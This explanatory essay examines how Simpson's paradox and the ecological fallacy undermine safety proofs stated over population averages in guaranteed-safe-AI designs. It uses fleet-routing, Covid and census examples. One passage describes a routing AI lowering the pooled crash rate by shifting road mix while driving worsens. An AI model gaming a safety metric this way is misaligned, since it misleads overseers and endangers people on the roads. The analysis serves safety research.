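# Simpson's paradox and the ecological fallacy in safety bounds on population averages

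## World models, safety specifications and population-level variables

Simpson's paradox and the ecological fallacy are two ways that averages can mislead people. In Simpson's paradox, the average over a whole population moves in one direction while the average in every subgroup moves in the other. The ecological fallacy is inferring a relation between individuals (graduates commit less crime) from a relation between group averages (districts with more graduates have less crime). Both are relevant to efforts in AI safety to prove mathematically that an AI system will keep its effects on the world within acceptable limits. Such a proof concerns the variables of a mathematical model, which are often totals, averages or rates over many people, vehicles or journeys.

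### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this project and set out its general form in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They start from the limits of testing, which can find failures, though some may remain after testers stop finding them. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. If an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without the test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, provided driving conditions stay the same. "Probably" is fairly weak here, since a vehicle that fails once per million miles on average still has about a 37% chance of completing its first million without a failure. Conditions may also change, for instance if human drivers grow used to autonomous vehicles and start to drive more aggressively around them.

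Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want safety claims to rest on an explicit model, and their design has three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. Engineers can write one by hand, as they have for aircraft controllers, or a learning algorithm can produce one from data. The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. For a self-driving car, it might include the rules of the road and a requirement not to injure anyone. The *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model or, if it can't, bounds the probability of a violation.

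Their appendix formalises this with functions. A policy π takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns a probability distribution over its next action. A world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, so that it can represent ignorance as well as chance. A modeller who doesn't know how often pedestrians will step into the road can allow a range of behaviour and make the verifier check all of it. The specification ψ takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permissible set.

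The real world is not an argument of ψ, so the verifier's results are about π acting in *m* and apply to actual roads and people only as far as *m* resembles them. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this and suggest ways to deal with it. One is to discount for model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy verified as safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, this bound is about 90% over a hundred steps and about 37% over a thousand. Another is to monitor the system while it runs and hand control to a simpler backup when observations stop matching the model.

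Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, illustrates the same dependence with a warehouse delivery robot. The robot learns its job mostly in the main corridor, then finds a shortcut it has rarely visited. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. Delgrange wants the verifier to treat such a route as uncertified until the robot has gathered more data.

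The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs the agenda with a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched, but the programme has changed its focus. As of late 2026, its two remaining strands are tools for machine-checked proofs and the use of those tools in cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight new projects (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). Ammann explains in the programme thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that AI models had improved faster than expected and that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper" had become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

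### How much detail a model needs

Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to describe the world finely enough to express the safety specification, and to cover every future effect relevant to that specification, erring where feasible on the side of allowing too much. They do not otherwise require the model to be complete. They note that a more abstract state space can make some specifications easier to state and verification more tractable, but may make predictions less accurate. They use the term *sound abstraction* for a simplified model that a verifier can safely rely on because it allows every behaviour the detailed model can show.

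Both requirements refer back to the specification. Suppose the specification is that a fleet of vehicles has at most 7 crashes per million miles. A model that contains only the fleet's total miles and total crashes is detailed enough to express that. The people who asked for a safe fleet may have wanted a cap on the average, or they may have wanted some assurance for each driver or for the pedestrians in one particular town. The granularity requirement doesn't settle which, because that choice is made earlier, when somebody writes the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues say the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. That is sensible, but it doesn't ensure that the people deliberating will notice they have agreed on an average.

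The difference between a population average and the risk in a single case is easy to miss, because safety engineers usually work with averages. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that regulators could state a required level of safety as the yearly frequency of harmful events of a given size. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that engineers later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Both measures describe a whole population of events or bridges, so a traveller may learn only a little from them about the safety of a particular bridge.

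*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey that draws on 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer that a world model is safe, since errors can enter at any stage, from the first observations to the feedback that updates the model, and then lead to unsafe decisions. A model of totals has a separate problem. It can predict every one of its variables perfectly and still contain no information about how the harm is spread.

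### Population-level variables

A *population-level variable* is a model variable that describes many individuals at once, usually as a total, mean, rate or median. An individual-level variable has a separate value for each individual, such as the number of crashes each van had last year. A population-level variable is computed from all the vans' counts, and its value stays the same if two vans swap their counts. A total of ten crashes among a hundred vans might mean that ten vans had one crash each, or that a single van had all ten.

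People often confuse individual and group variables by using the same word for both. *Children's and adolescents' snacking*, a study of school classes, measured how much each pupil preferred unhealthy food and also used the mean preference of each class. It called these "individual preference" and "class preference" because the meaning of a variable depends on the level at which it is measured. For example, a pupil who doesn't like crisps can be in a class with a strong average preference for them.

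*Clarifying the Use of Aggregated Exposures in Multilevel Models* gives a useful test for borderline cases. An average over everyone in a group has the same value for every member, so it is a population-level variable. An average over everyone *else* in the group can differ from member to member, which makes it an individual-level variable. For example, "the crash rate of this depot" is population-level, while "the crash rate of the other vans at this van's depot" is individual-level.

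Population-level variables can also describe smaller populations. The crash rate on motorways is narrower than the crash rate on all roads, but it still covers many drivers. Splitting a total into parts therefore gives a more detailed model, but not necessarily one that describes individuals.

### The fleet and two models of it

Ammann lists transport routing and fleet planning among the areas where verified planning tools might one day be useful. Suppose an AI system chooses routes for a company's large fleet of delivery vans. In principle, one could model each van as Dalrymple and colleagues sketch for a single autonomous vehicle, including the surrounding traffic, weather, time of day and behaviour of people nearby. A verifier would probably struggle with such a model for thousands of vans over a year, and a planner would be tempted to use totals instead.

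The *coarse model* has two variables, total miles *M* and total crashes *C*. The safety specification uses one *safety predicate*, a condition on the model's variables that is either true or false. Here the condition is that the crash rate *C*/*M* is at most 7 per million miles. The *refined model* splits both totals by type of road, so it has four variables: miles on motorways, crashes on motorways, miles on city streets and crashes on city streets. Adding these up gives the coarse totals, but the totals don't determine the four refined variables, as three made-up years show.

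| | Motorway miles (millions) | Motorway crashes | City miles (millions) | City crashes | Motorway rate | City rate | Rate for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year A | 40 | 40 | 60 | 660 | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| Year B | 50 | 350 | 50 | 350 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Year C | 90 | 450 | 10 | 250 | 5 | 25 | 7 |

The coarse model represents all three years identically, as 100 million miles and 700 crashes. The predicate "at most 7" is true in all three, and any other condition on *M* and *C* would hold in all of them or in none. Yet a city mile in year C carries more than three times the crash risk of one in year B.

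### The pooled rate as a weighted average

The last column holds the *pooled rate*, the rate computed over the whole population without regard to subgroups. It has an exact relation to the subgroup rates. Let a *partition* divide the population into subgroups that do not overlap and leave nobody out. Write Mₖ and Cₖ for the miles and crashes in subgroup *k*, with some miles in every subgroup, and rₖ = Cₖ/Mₖ for its crash rate. Write wₖ = Mₖ/M for its share of all miles. These shares are the *mix*. Then the pooled rate *R* is the average of the subgroup rates, weighted by the mix, and it always lies between the lowest and the highest of them. The proof takes two lines:

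1. R = C/M = (C₁ + … + Cₙ)/M = (M₁/M)(C₁/M₁) + … + (Mₙ/M)(Cₙ/Mₙ) = w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ.
2. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so putting the lowest rate in place of every rₖ cannot raise the sum and putting in the highest cannot lower it; hence lowest rₖ ≤ R ≤ highest rₖ.

For year A the first line gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 11 = 7, and 7 does lie between 1 and 11.

The identity is easy to misapply. The weights must be shares of the rate's denominator, which here is miles. An analyst who weighted the two rates equally because half the vans worked on motorways and half in the city would get 6 for year A, which is not the fleet's actual rate. The subgroups must also form a partition. If a clerk records a van's crash under both types of road because the journey used both, the parts no longer add up to the total. The formula covers means and rates but not medians, because the medians and sizes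 of two subgroups do not determine the median of the whole.

The formula also shows that a pooled rate can change because the subgroup rates change or because the mix changes. If 10 million of year A's miles moved from city streets to motorways and both subgroup rates stayed the same, the pooled rate would fall from 7 to 6, although neither type of road would be any safer. In this case the fall would reflect a real reduction of 100 crashes. But a routing system chooses roads, so it partly controls the weights in the average that is supposed to measure its safety.

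The second line of the proof bounds the pooled rate at any one time. Between two periods, the weights can change along with the rates, which allows the reversal in Simpson's paradox. Suppose a verifier has proved, in the coarse model, that the fleet's crash rate will stay at or below 7, or that it will fall from one year to the next, and that the coarse model predicts both of its totals without error. What does this imply about the crash rate on the motorways, or on the city streets?

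## Simpson's paradox: an average that improves while every subgroup worsens

A proof that the fleet's crash rate will fall doesn't establish whether either type of road will become safer, because the pooled rate can fall while the rates on motorways and city streets both rise. Such a *reversal* can occur without extreme numbers.

### The fleet before and after

Suppose the vans drive 100 million miles a year, half on motorways and half in the city. The company then hands routing to the AI system, which moves most of the miles onto motorways. The company also shortens its delivery slots, so drivers hurry on both types of road.

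| | Motorway miles (millions) | Motorway crashes | City miles (millions) | City crashes | Motorway rate | City rate | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 100 | 50 | 500 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| After | 90 | 270 | 10 | 120 | 3 | 12 | 3.9 |

The motorway rate has risen by half and the city rate by a fifth, yet the pooled rate has fallen by 35%. In the coarse model, the only change is a drop from 600 crashes to 390 over the same mileage. If the specification requires a lower crash rate than the year before, a verifier could correctly prove in that model that the system meets it. But a manager who concluded from the proof that the vans were driving more safely would be wrong about both types of road.

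At the old rates, a million city miles brought 8 more crashes than a million motorway miles, so moving 40 million miles out of the city would have cut crashes by 320, from 600 to 280. The higher rates from hurried driving add back just over a third of that, 90 crashes on the motorways and 20 in the city, which brings the total to 390.

The fall in crashes is real, but the fleet could have had 320 fewer crashes instead of 210, and nobody could work that out from the totals. Whether the company should act on that fall or on the subgroup rates depends on why the mix changed and what the company wants to know.

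### Separating the rates from the mix

Demographers have long had this problem because they compare death rates between populations with different age structures. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa published a method that divides the difference between two pooled rates into a part due to differences in the subgroup rates and a part due to differences in the mix of subgroups. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) sets out her formula and shows how it relates to a regression method that economists use for the same purpose.

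Write *w* and *r* for a subgroup's share of the miles and its crash rate before the change, and *w′* and *r′* for the same quantities afterwards. The subgroup contributes *wr* to the old pooled rate and *w′r′* to the new one. The difference splits exactly:

w′r′ − wr = ½(w + w′)(r′ − r) + ½(r + r′)(w′ − w)

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, since the terms in *wr′* and *w′r* cancel. The rate part is the change in the subgroup's rate times its average share, and the mix part is the change in its share times its average rate. The sum of the mix parts over all subgroups is the *composition effect*, the part of the change in the pooled rate that comes from the change in the mix.

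| | Rate part | Mix part |
|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 0.7 × (+1) = +0.7 | 2.5 × (+0.4) = +1.0 |
| City streets | 0.3 × (+2) = +0.6 | 11 × (−0.4) = −4.4 |
| Whole fleet | +1.3 | −3.4 |

The two totals add up to −2.1, the change from 6 to 3.9. The individual entries for the mix mean little by themselves. The +1.0 for motorways arises only because more miles on motorways bring more crashes there, and it has to be read together with the −4.4 for the miles that left the city.

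Kitagawa's averaging is a convention. An analyst could instead multiply each change in rate by the old share, which gives +1.5, and each change in share by the old rate, which gives −3.2. This leaves a remainder of −0.4 because the rates and the mix changed together. Kitagawa also had a three-part version that reports this remainder. Both versions show here that driving got worse and the mix got better, which is probably what the company most needs to know.

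*Standardisation* is an older and simpler check that applies one fixed mix of roads to both periods. At the old mix, the new rates give 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 12 = 7.5, against 6 before, so the vans would have had 750 crashes instead of 600. At the new mix, the new rates give 3.9 and the old rates give 2.8. The average rises with either mix, but the size of the rise depends on which one the analyst picks.

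Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that Kitagawa's method needs only the subgroup rates and shares, so an analyst can use it without records of individuals. For the fleet, the refined model's four variables are enough, but the coarse model's two are not.

The method also takes the partition as given. Suppose the original 50 million city miles consisted of 40 million on wide streets, with 9.5 crashes per million, and 10 million on an old town's narrow streets, with 12, for an average of 10. If the system moved all the wide-street miles to motorways and left the old-town miles alone, the city rate would rise from 10 to 12 without any street becoming more dangerous. Kitagawa's formula would still count the city's +0.6 as a change in rates, because a partition into city streets and motorways doesn't separate wide streets from narrow ones.

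### Three forms of the paradox

"Simpson's paradox" refers to several related effects, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) distinguishes. Its definitions concern a treatment and a success rate, but they apply to the fleet if "treatment" means the later year and "success" means a crash. Let Δ be the change in the pooled crash rate and Δₖ the change in the crash rate of subgroup *k*.

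- *Yule's association paradox*: every Δₖ is zero, but Δ is not.
- *Association reversal*: Δ is zero or negative while every Δₖ is zero or positive, or the other way round, and at least one of these changes is not zero.
- *The amalgamation paradox*: Δ is larger than every Δₖ, or smaller than every Δₖ.

In the earlier example, moving 10 million of year A's miles to motorways produced Yule's association paradox. Every case of this paradox is also an association reversal, because when every subgroup change is zero, a pooled change in either direction meets the definition of a reversal. An association reversal is almost always an amalgamation paradox. For instance, if Δ is negative or zero and every Δₖ is positive, then Δ is smaller than all of them. The exception is a tie, in which the pooled change and at least one subgroup change are both exactly zero.

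The fleet can go through these forms without any further change in its subgroup rates. Keep the new rates at 3 and 12, and vary only the share of miles that the system puts on motorways:

| Motorway share afterwards | New pooled rate | Change from 6 | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | +1.5 | None: the change lies between +1 and +2 |
| 60% | 6.6 | +0.6 | Amalgamation paradox only |
| Two-thirds | 6 | 0 | Association reversal, with no pooled change |
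| 90% | 3.9 | −2.1 | Association reversal, with a pooled improvement |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats association reversal as the standard form of Simpson's paradox, and most discussions concern it. The amalgamation paradox can also mislead people about safety. At a 60% motorway share, the pooled rate rises, as both subgroup rates do, so there is no reversal. But it rises by only 0.6, which is less than the rise on motorways (+1) or in the city (+2).

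### Simpson's table

Karl Pearson described effects of this kind in 1899, as did Udny Yule in 1903. A 1934 logic textbook by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel included an exercise with a full reversal. The statistician Edward Simpson published his paper on contingency tables (tables that count cases by category) in 1951. Simpson did not regard the effect as a paradox, according to *When Numbers Mislead Us* (Charpentier, 2025), and it acquired that name only in the 1970s.

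Simpson's numbers describe 52 patients, some of whom received a treatment:

| | Treated patients who recovered | Untreated patients who recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 of 13 (61.5%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Women | 12 of 27 (44%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

The treatment appears to help both men and women, but to make no difference to patients overall. This is the same pattern as in the fleet with two-thirds of its miles on motorways. Men in the table recover more often than women with or without the treatment, and most of the treated patients are women, while most of the untreated ones are men. If the treated and untreated groups both had the sex ratio of the whole sample (20 men to 32 women), about 51% of patients would recover with the treatment and 47% without it.

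The statistician Colin Blyth gave this explanation a general form in 1972. As *Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (2014) presents it, a reversal can occur only if the two pooled rates weight the subgroups differently. The table illustrates the arithmetic but would be poor evidence about an actual medicine, because it includes only five untreated women. One more recovery among them would have raised their rate from 40% to 60%, well above that of the treated women.

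### Covid-19 deaths in Italy and China

von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf (2020), in *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates*, found a reversal in official figures from early in the pandemic. The case fatality rate is the share of confirmed cases that end in death. They compared a Chinese study of 44,672 cases, dated 17 February 2020, with an Italian report of 8,026 cases, dated 9 March.

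| Age | Fatality rate, Italy | Fatality rate, China | Share of Italy's cases | Share of China's cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0% | 0.2% | 11% | 27% |
| 40–49 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 11% | 19% |
| 50–59 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 18% | 22% |
| 60–69 | 2.5% | 3.6% | 18% | 19% |
| 70–79 | 6.4% | 8.0% | 22% | 9% |
| 80 and over | 13.2% | 14.8% | 19% | 3% |
| All ages | 4.4% | 2.3% | 100% | 100% |

Italy had the lower rate in every row except the last. (Von Kügelgen and colleagues use ten-year age groups throughout, and the countries tie in the under-ten group because neither recorded a death there.) The order reverses in the last row because about 60% of Italy's confirmed cases were people aged 60 or over, compared with 31% of China's, and the disease is far more dangerous for older people.

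von Kügelgen and colleagues then separated the two influences in much the same way as standardisation does. Applying Italy's age-specific rates to China's case mix lowered China's overall rate by 0.8 percentage points. Applying Italy's case mix to China's age-specific rates raised it by 3.3 points. The actual difference was 2.2 points, so the two parts don't add up exactly, for the same reason that the fleet had −0.4 left over. Kitagawa's averaging would give about −0.9 for the rates and +3.1 for the mix.

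They interpret these numbers causally, as how fatality in China would have changed with Italy's "approach" (hospitals, policies and everything else apart from age) or with Italy's case mix. This interpretation, unlike the arithmetic, requires that no unmeasured factor affects both of the variables they compare, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

Over the eleven weeks that von Kügelgen and colleagues tracked, the effect of Italy's case mix stayed between about 3 and 3.5 points, but the effect of its age-specific rates turned from negative to positive in mid-March and kept rising. By 26 May Italy's overall rate had reached 13.7%. The age of Italy's patients was the right explanation for its high overall rate in early March, but largely the wrong one a month later. The change of sign coincided with reports that hospitals in northern Italy were close to collapse, though the researchers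 say they can only speculate about the cause.

Another problem with the early comparison is that deaths lag behind confirmed cases. Italy's case count rose from 8,026 to 13,317 in the three days after the first report. Many of those patients had not yet recovered or died, so Italy's early fatality rates were probably too low at every age. The two countries also tested different people, which affects both the rates and the case mix. The figures are good evidence that reversals occur in statistics that governments rely on, but weaker evidence that Italian patients were ever safer than Chinese patients of the same age.

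### How often reversals occur

In 2009, Marios Pavlides and Michael Perlman estimated how common reversals are in the simplest case, a table of eight proportions covering two conditions, two outcomes and two subgroups. *Association and Simpson conversion in 2×2×2 contingency tables* (2018) reports that the probability of a reversal is 1 in 60, or about 1.7%, if every possible set of eight proportions is equally likely. Pavlides and Perlman's simulations suggested this figure, and their paper includes a proof by Petros Hadjicostas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a different standard assumption about how the proportions vary also gives a probability below 3%, but cautions that the practical value of these estimates depends on whether the sampling assumptions are sensible for real data.

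The figure of 1 in 60 is less reassuring than it looks, because it counts only cases in which both subgroups go against the pooled result. *Odds are the sign is right* (2023), which uses the same method of random sampling, calls this the strong form of the paradox and distinguishes it from a weak form, in which at least one subgroup goes against the pooled result. Every strong case is also a weak one, so the weak form is at least as common. It may also matter more for safety, since people who live beside a dangerous city street gain little when only the motorways improve.

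The company could also partition its fleet's miles by road, town, time of day, age of van or experience of driver. If each of sixty partitions has a 1 in 60 chance of showing a reversal, the expected number of reversals is one. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) presents algorithms that search for reversals in large datasets, where the number of possible comparisons grows exponentially with the number of recorded attributes. Between 20.3% and 47.8% of the reversals in the paper's real datasets were redundant, meaning they described the same pattern under another label. If every van at one depot is electric and every other van is diesel, for example, splitting the fleet by depot may add nothing to splitting it by engine. A long list of reversals can therefore exaggerate the number of separate problems.

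Real mixes also change for reasons that a random table doesn't capture. Downey (2021), in *In Search Of*, found that support for legal abortion had fallen over time at every level of education, at least under some conditions, while support overall had risen, because a slow and lasting change in the population had brought more people to the higher levels. Among the 132 ordered pairs of places that von Kügelgen and colleagues compared, the effect of the age-specific rates and the effect of the case mix had opposite signs in 64. A reversal also requires that the rates differ in the same direction in every age group and that the mix outweigh the rates, so 64 is not a count of reversals, but it suggests that the two effects often oppose each other in practice.

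Pavlides and Perlman's estimate is least useful when a person or system can choose the mix of subgroups. Charpentier describes how a hospital can climb a ranking by admitting less serious cases. In his invented example, 60% of frail patients and 20% of healthy ones die at hospital A, compared with 70% and 30% at hospital B. Hospital B is worse for both kinds of patient, but its overall death rate is 40%, against 50% at hospital A, because three-quarters of its patients are healthy and three-quarters of hospital A's are frail.

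The routing system can improve its average as a hospital can by selecting its patients, even if nobody intends to deceive. At rates of 3 crashes per million miles on motorways and 12 on city streets, every million miles moved from city streets to motorways removes 9 crashes from the total. A system set to minimise the pooled rate will make such moves whenever it can, and each one lets driving get worse without the pooled rate rising above its starting level. Once 90% of the miles are on motorways at a rate of 3, the city rate could rise from 10 to almost 33 before the pooled rate returned to 6.

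How much the system can change the share of city miles depends on the deliveries. A van with a parcel for a flat in the old town has to drive some city miles, and if most customers live there, the system may have little control over that share. A company that also lets the system decide which orders to accept would give it much more control.

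## The ecological fallacy: what group averages say about individuals

Checking the fleet for a reversal requires the crash rate on each type of road, but often nobody has recorded it. A city may publish each district's overall crash rate and AI vehicles' share of its traffic, but not record which vehicles crashed. An analyst with only those figures may try to infer from the pattern across districts whether AI vehicles crash more often than human drivers.

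Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages in this way risks the *ecological fallacy*, a term the sociologist Hanan Selvin coined in 1958. Statisticians have long used "ecological" for data that describe an environment, such as a district, rather than the people in it, as the political scientist Gary King explains in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1997).

The ecological fallacy resembles Simpson's paradox, but the analyst has less data. With Simpson's paradox, the analyst has both the pooled rate and the subgroup rates, all correct, and has to decide which to act on. An analyst who commits the ecological fallacy has only the averages and makes a claim about figures nobody has collected.

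Researchers mostly take this risk for practical reasons. *Assessing and adjusting for bias in ecological analysis using multiple sample datasets* notes that records linking each person's exposure to their outcome often don't exist, and that researchers also use group data to study rare events. The second reason applies to crashes, which are also rare.

### Robinson's correlations

William Robinson (1950) gave the best-known demonstration of the problem in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*. He used the 1930 US census, which recorded the race, birthplace and literacy of 97 million people aged ten and over, to measure how strongly illiteracy correlated with race and with foreign birth. Correlations run from −1 (one thing always falls as the other rises) to +1 (they always rise together).

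He calculated each correlation across individual people, across states, and across the Census Bureau's nine large divisions of the country. The last two were *ecological correlations*, which compared the percentages for whole areas.

| | Individuals | 48 states | Nine divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black and being illiterate | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born and being illiterate | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

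For race, the ecological correlations have the right sign but are far too large. About 16% of Black people in the census were illiterate, against 3% of white people, a big gap but far from the near-perfect relation one might infer from a correlation of 0.946. For foreign birth, even the sign is wrong. Immigrants were about three times as likely to be illiterate as native-born people (9.9% against 3.1%), yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, because immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate.

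Robinson also gave a formula for the discrepancy. Let *r* be the correlation between individuals in the whole population, *r*ᵢₙ the average correlation between individuals inside each area, and *r*ₑ the ecological correlation. Let *a* and *b* measure how strongly the two characteristics cluster by area, so that *a*² is the fraction of the variation in the first characteristic that lies between areas rather than within them. Then:

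rₑ = [r − rᵢₙ √(1 − a²) √(1 − b²)] / (ab)

Clustering is usually weak, so *ab* is small, and dividing by it magnifies any gap between the two terms in the numerator. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.3, so 9% of the variation lies between areas, and *r* is 0.2. If the correlation inside areas is also 0.2, the ecological correlation is 0.2. If the correlation inside areas is 0.13, the ecological correlation is 0.91, and if it is 0.25, the ecological correlation is −0.31.

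Robinson argued that the correlation inside areas is rarely larger than the correlation in the whole population, so ecological correlations will usually be too strong. His own figures for foreign birth are an exception. By his formula, the ecological correlation in those figures can be negative only if the correlation inside the divisions is larger than 0.118, the correlation in the whole population. His main conclusion still holds, since he needed to show only that ecological and individual correlations can differ greatly.

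In 2011, Manfred te Grotenhuis and colleagues reported that Robinson had used the wrong state figures. They corrected the state-level correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy from −0.53 to −0.46, which is still opposite in sign to the correlation for individuals. *Revisiting Robinson* (Subramanian, Jones and colleagues, 2009) analysed the same census with a model that included both personal characteristics and state laws. It found that differences in the states' racial and immigrant make-up could not account for the differences in their illiteracy. States with segregated schooling had much higher illiteracy, especially among Black people, and allowing for differences between states considerably weakened the link between illiteracy and race or birthplace.

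Subramanian and colleagues therefore also warn of an "individualistic fallacy", studying individuals as though the places they live in made no difference. The same mistake is possible with vehicles, because their crash rates depend partly on where they drive. Combining data on individuals with data on places makes it possible to study both, which averages alone seldom allow. In *Multi-level modelling, the ecologic fallacy, and hybrid study designs*, Wakefield (2009) takes Robinson's basic message to be that group data can estimate individual associations only in very rare situations.

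### Three districts

Suppose the delivery company introduces self-driving vans. They cover 20% of the miles in one district, 50% in another and 80% in a third, and every district has the same total mileage. The rates below are crashes per million miles.

| | AI share of miles | Human rate | AI rate | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 20% | 10 | 11 | 10.2 |
| District 2 | 50% | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
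| District 3 | 80% | 2 | 3 | 2.8 |

The AI vans have 1 more crash per million miles than human drivers in every district, but the company records only each district's AI share and pooled crash rate. These three pairs of numbers lie exactly on a straight line, with the crash rate falling by 3.7 for every 30 percentage points of AI driving. Extending the line gives 12.7 crashes per million miles for human drivers at 0% AI and 0.3 for AI vans at 100%. The analyst would conclude that the AI vans are about forty times safer.

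The line slopes downwards because the company put most of its AI vans in the safest district. Human drivers also crash less there, at 2 crashes per million miles instead of 10, so reading the slope as the effect of the AI vans wrongly credits them with the whole difference between the districts.

Better records would remove only part of the error if the analyst then pooled them across districts. Over all three districts combined, the AI vans have 5.4 crashes per million miles and the human drivers have 7.6. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, since the AI vans are worse in each district. Pooling makes them look better by 2.2 crashes per million miles, but the line makes them look better by 12.3, so an ecological estimate can be much further from the truth than a pooled comparison of the same vehicles.

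### What the totals rule out

Group data still carry some information about individuals, and part of it needs no assumptions about behaviour. In 1953, the sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis showed how to find the highest and lowest subgroup rates that a set of totals allows. For crash rates, the upper bound follows from the formula for the pooled rate. If a subgroup drives a share *w* of the miles at a rate *r*, and everyone else drives the rest at a rate *r′*, then:

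1. R = wr + (1 − w)r′.
2. r′ cannot be negative, so R ≥ wr, and therefore r ≤ R/w.

In District 3, the AI vans' rate can be at most 2.8/0.8 = 3.5, which is close to the true rate of 3. In District 2 the bound is 13, and in District 1 it is 10.2/0.2 = 51, which is almost useless. The bound gets looser as a subgroup's share of the population shrinks, and the same is true when a safety specification caps the pooled rate.

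The bounds don't show which vehicles are safer, even in District 3. Any pair of rates with 0.8 × AI rate + 0.2 × human rate = 2.8 is possible, from an AI rate of 0 and a human rate of 14 to an AI rate of 3.5 and a human rate of 0. Outside information can narrow the range. If the police knew that human drivers there had at least 1.5 crashes per million miles, the AI rate could be no higher than about 3.1.

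For proportions, which can't exceed 100%, the totals also give a lower bound. King illustrates this with a referendum in two precincts of 100 voters each. Women cast 40% of the votes in one precinct and 60% in the other, and the share of voters who oppose the measure is also 40% in the first and 60% in the second. These totals are consistent with all 100 women opposing the measure, as the pattern suggests, but also with only 20 of the 100 women opposing it, along with 80 of the 100 men.

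Cho and Manski, in *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference*, treat this as a problem of partial identification, meaning that the data limit the answer to a range. A more precise answer requires an assumption.

### Goodman's regression and King's method

The analyst's line through the three districts is an example of *Goodman's regression*, which the statistician Leo Goodman described in 1953. It regresses the groups' average outcomes on their composition and reads off the predicted values at 0% and 100%. US courts use estimates of this kind to decide whether Black and white voters prefer different candidates, since they can't see how individuals voted because the ballot is secret.

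King attended a federal trial in Ohio in 1994 where an expert witness used a version of this method. The witness estimated that 109.63% of Black voters in one district had supported the Democratic candidate. Of his 23 estimates for different districts and elections, 13 were above 100%. Such estimates are obviously wrong. The estimates for the three delivery districts, 12.7 and 0.3, are also wrong, but they are possible values and fall inside all of Duncan and Davis's bounds.

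Goodman's regression relies on the assumption that a subgroup's average rate does not depend on the subgroup's share of the area or on the area's size, as Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026) state in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*. In the example, human drivers would need to crash at the same rate in districts with few AI vans as in districts with many, and so would the AI vans. Human rates of 10, 6 and 2 violate this assumption. Goodman himself warned against taking it for granted.

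Kuriwaki and McCartan show how the assumption fails in the 1968 presidential election, in which George Wallace ran as a segregationist. In North Carolina, counties with larger Black populations gave Wallace more votes, but his support came from white voters, who backed him more strongly in the counties where more Black people lived. A survey found that only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states had voted for him. Someone who saw only the county figures might wrongly conclude that Black voters favoured him.

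King designed his method to improve on Goodman's regression. In *Geography, Statistics, and Ecological Inference*, he accepts a reviewer's description of it as a combination of that regression with Duncan and Davis's bounds. The method assumes that each area's pair of subgroup rates is drawn at random from a single bell-shaped distribution that is cut off at 0% and 100%. It estimates this distribution from all the areas together, then uses it to choose a likely pair for each area from among those its totals allow, so the estimates for an area can't be impossible. King compared the method's estimates with known true answers more than 16,000 times and reported that it consistently worked.

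In *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem*, Freedman, Klein and colleagues (1998) also tested King's method on data where the truth was known. They found its results far from the truth and judged its diagnostics unreliable. In *The Future of Ecological Inference Research* (1999), King replied that they had raised interesting issues but had misrepresented or misunderstood earlier research, his method and their own analyses. Freedman and colleagues later wrote that the method works with some datasets and fails with others, and that its diagnostics don't show which.

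Kuriwaki and McCartan support the critics on this point by showing that King's basic method relies on the same assumption as Goodman's regression, because it draws each area's rates without regard to the area's composition. King's bounds and distribution can make the estimates more precise, but they can't correct a bias caused by where people live. With the three districts, his method should do no better than the straight line, because it produces separate estimates for each area by dividing up the area's distance from the line, and here that distance is zero.

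A rival assumption, the *neighbourhood model*, fits just as well. In this model, all subgroups within an area behave alike and only areas differ, so the AI and human rates would both be 10.2 in District 1, 6.5 in District 2 and 2.8 in District 3.

| | AI rates in Districts 1, 2 and 3 | Human rates in Districts 1, 2 and 3 | Average rate if AI vans drove every mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodman's regression | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 12.7, 12.7, 12.7 | 0.3 |
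| Neighbourhood model | 10.2, 6.5, 2.8 | 10.2, 6.5, 2.8 | 6.5 |
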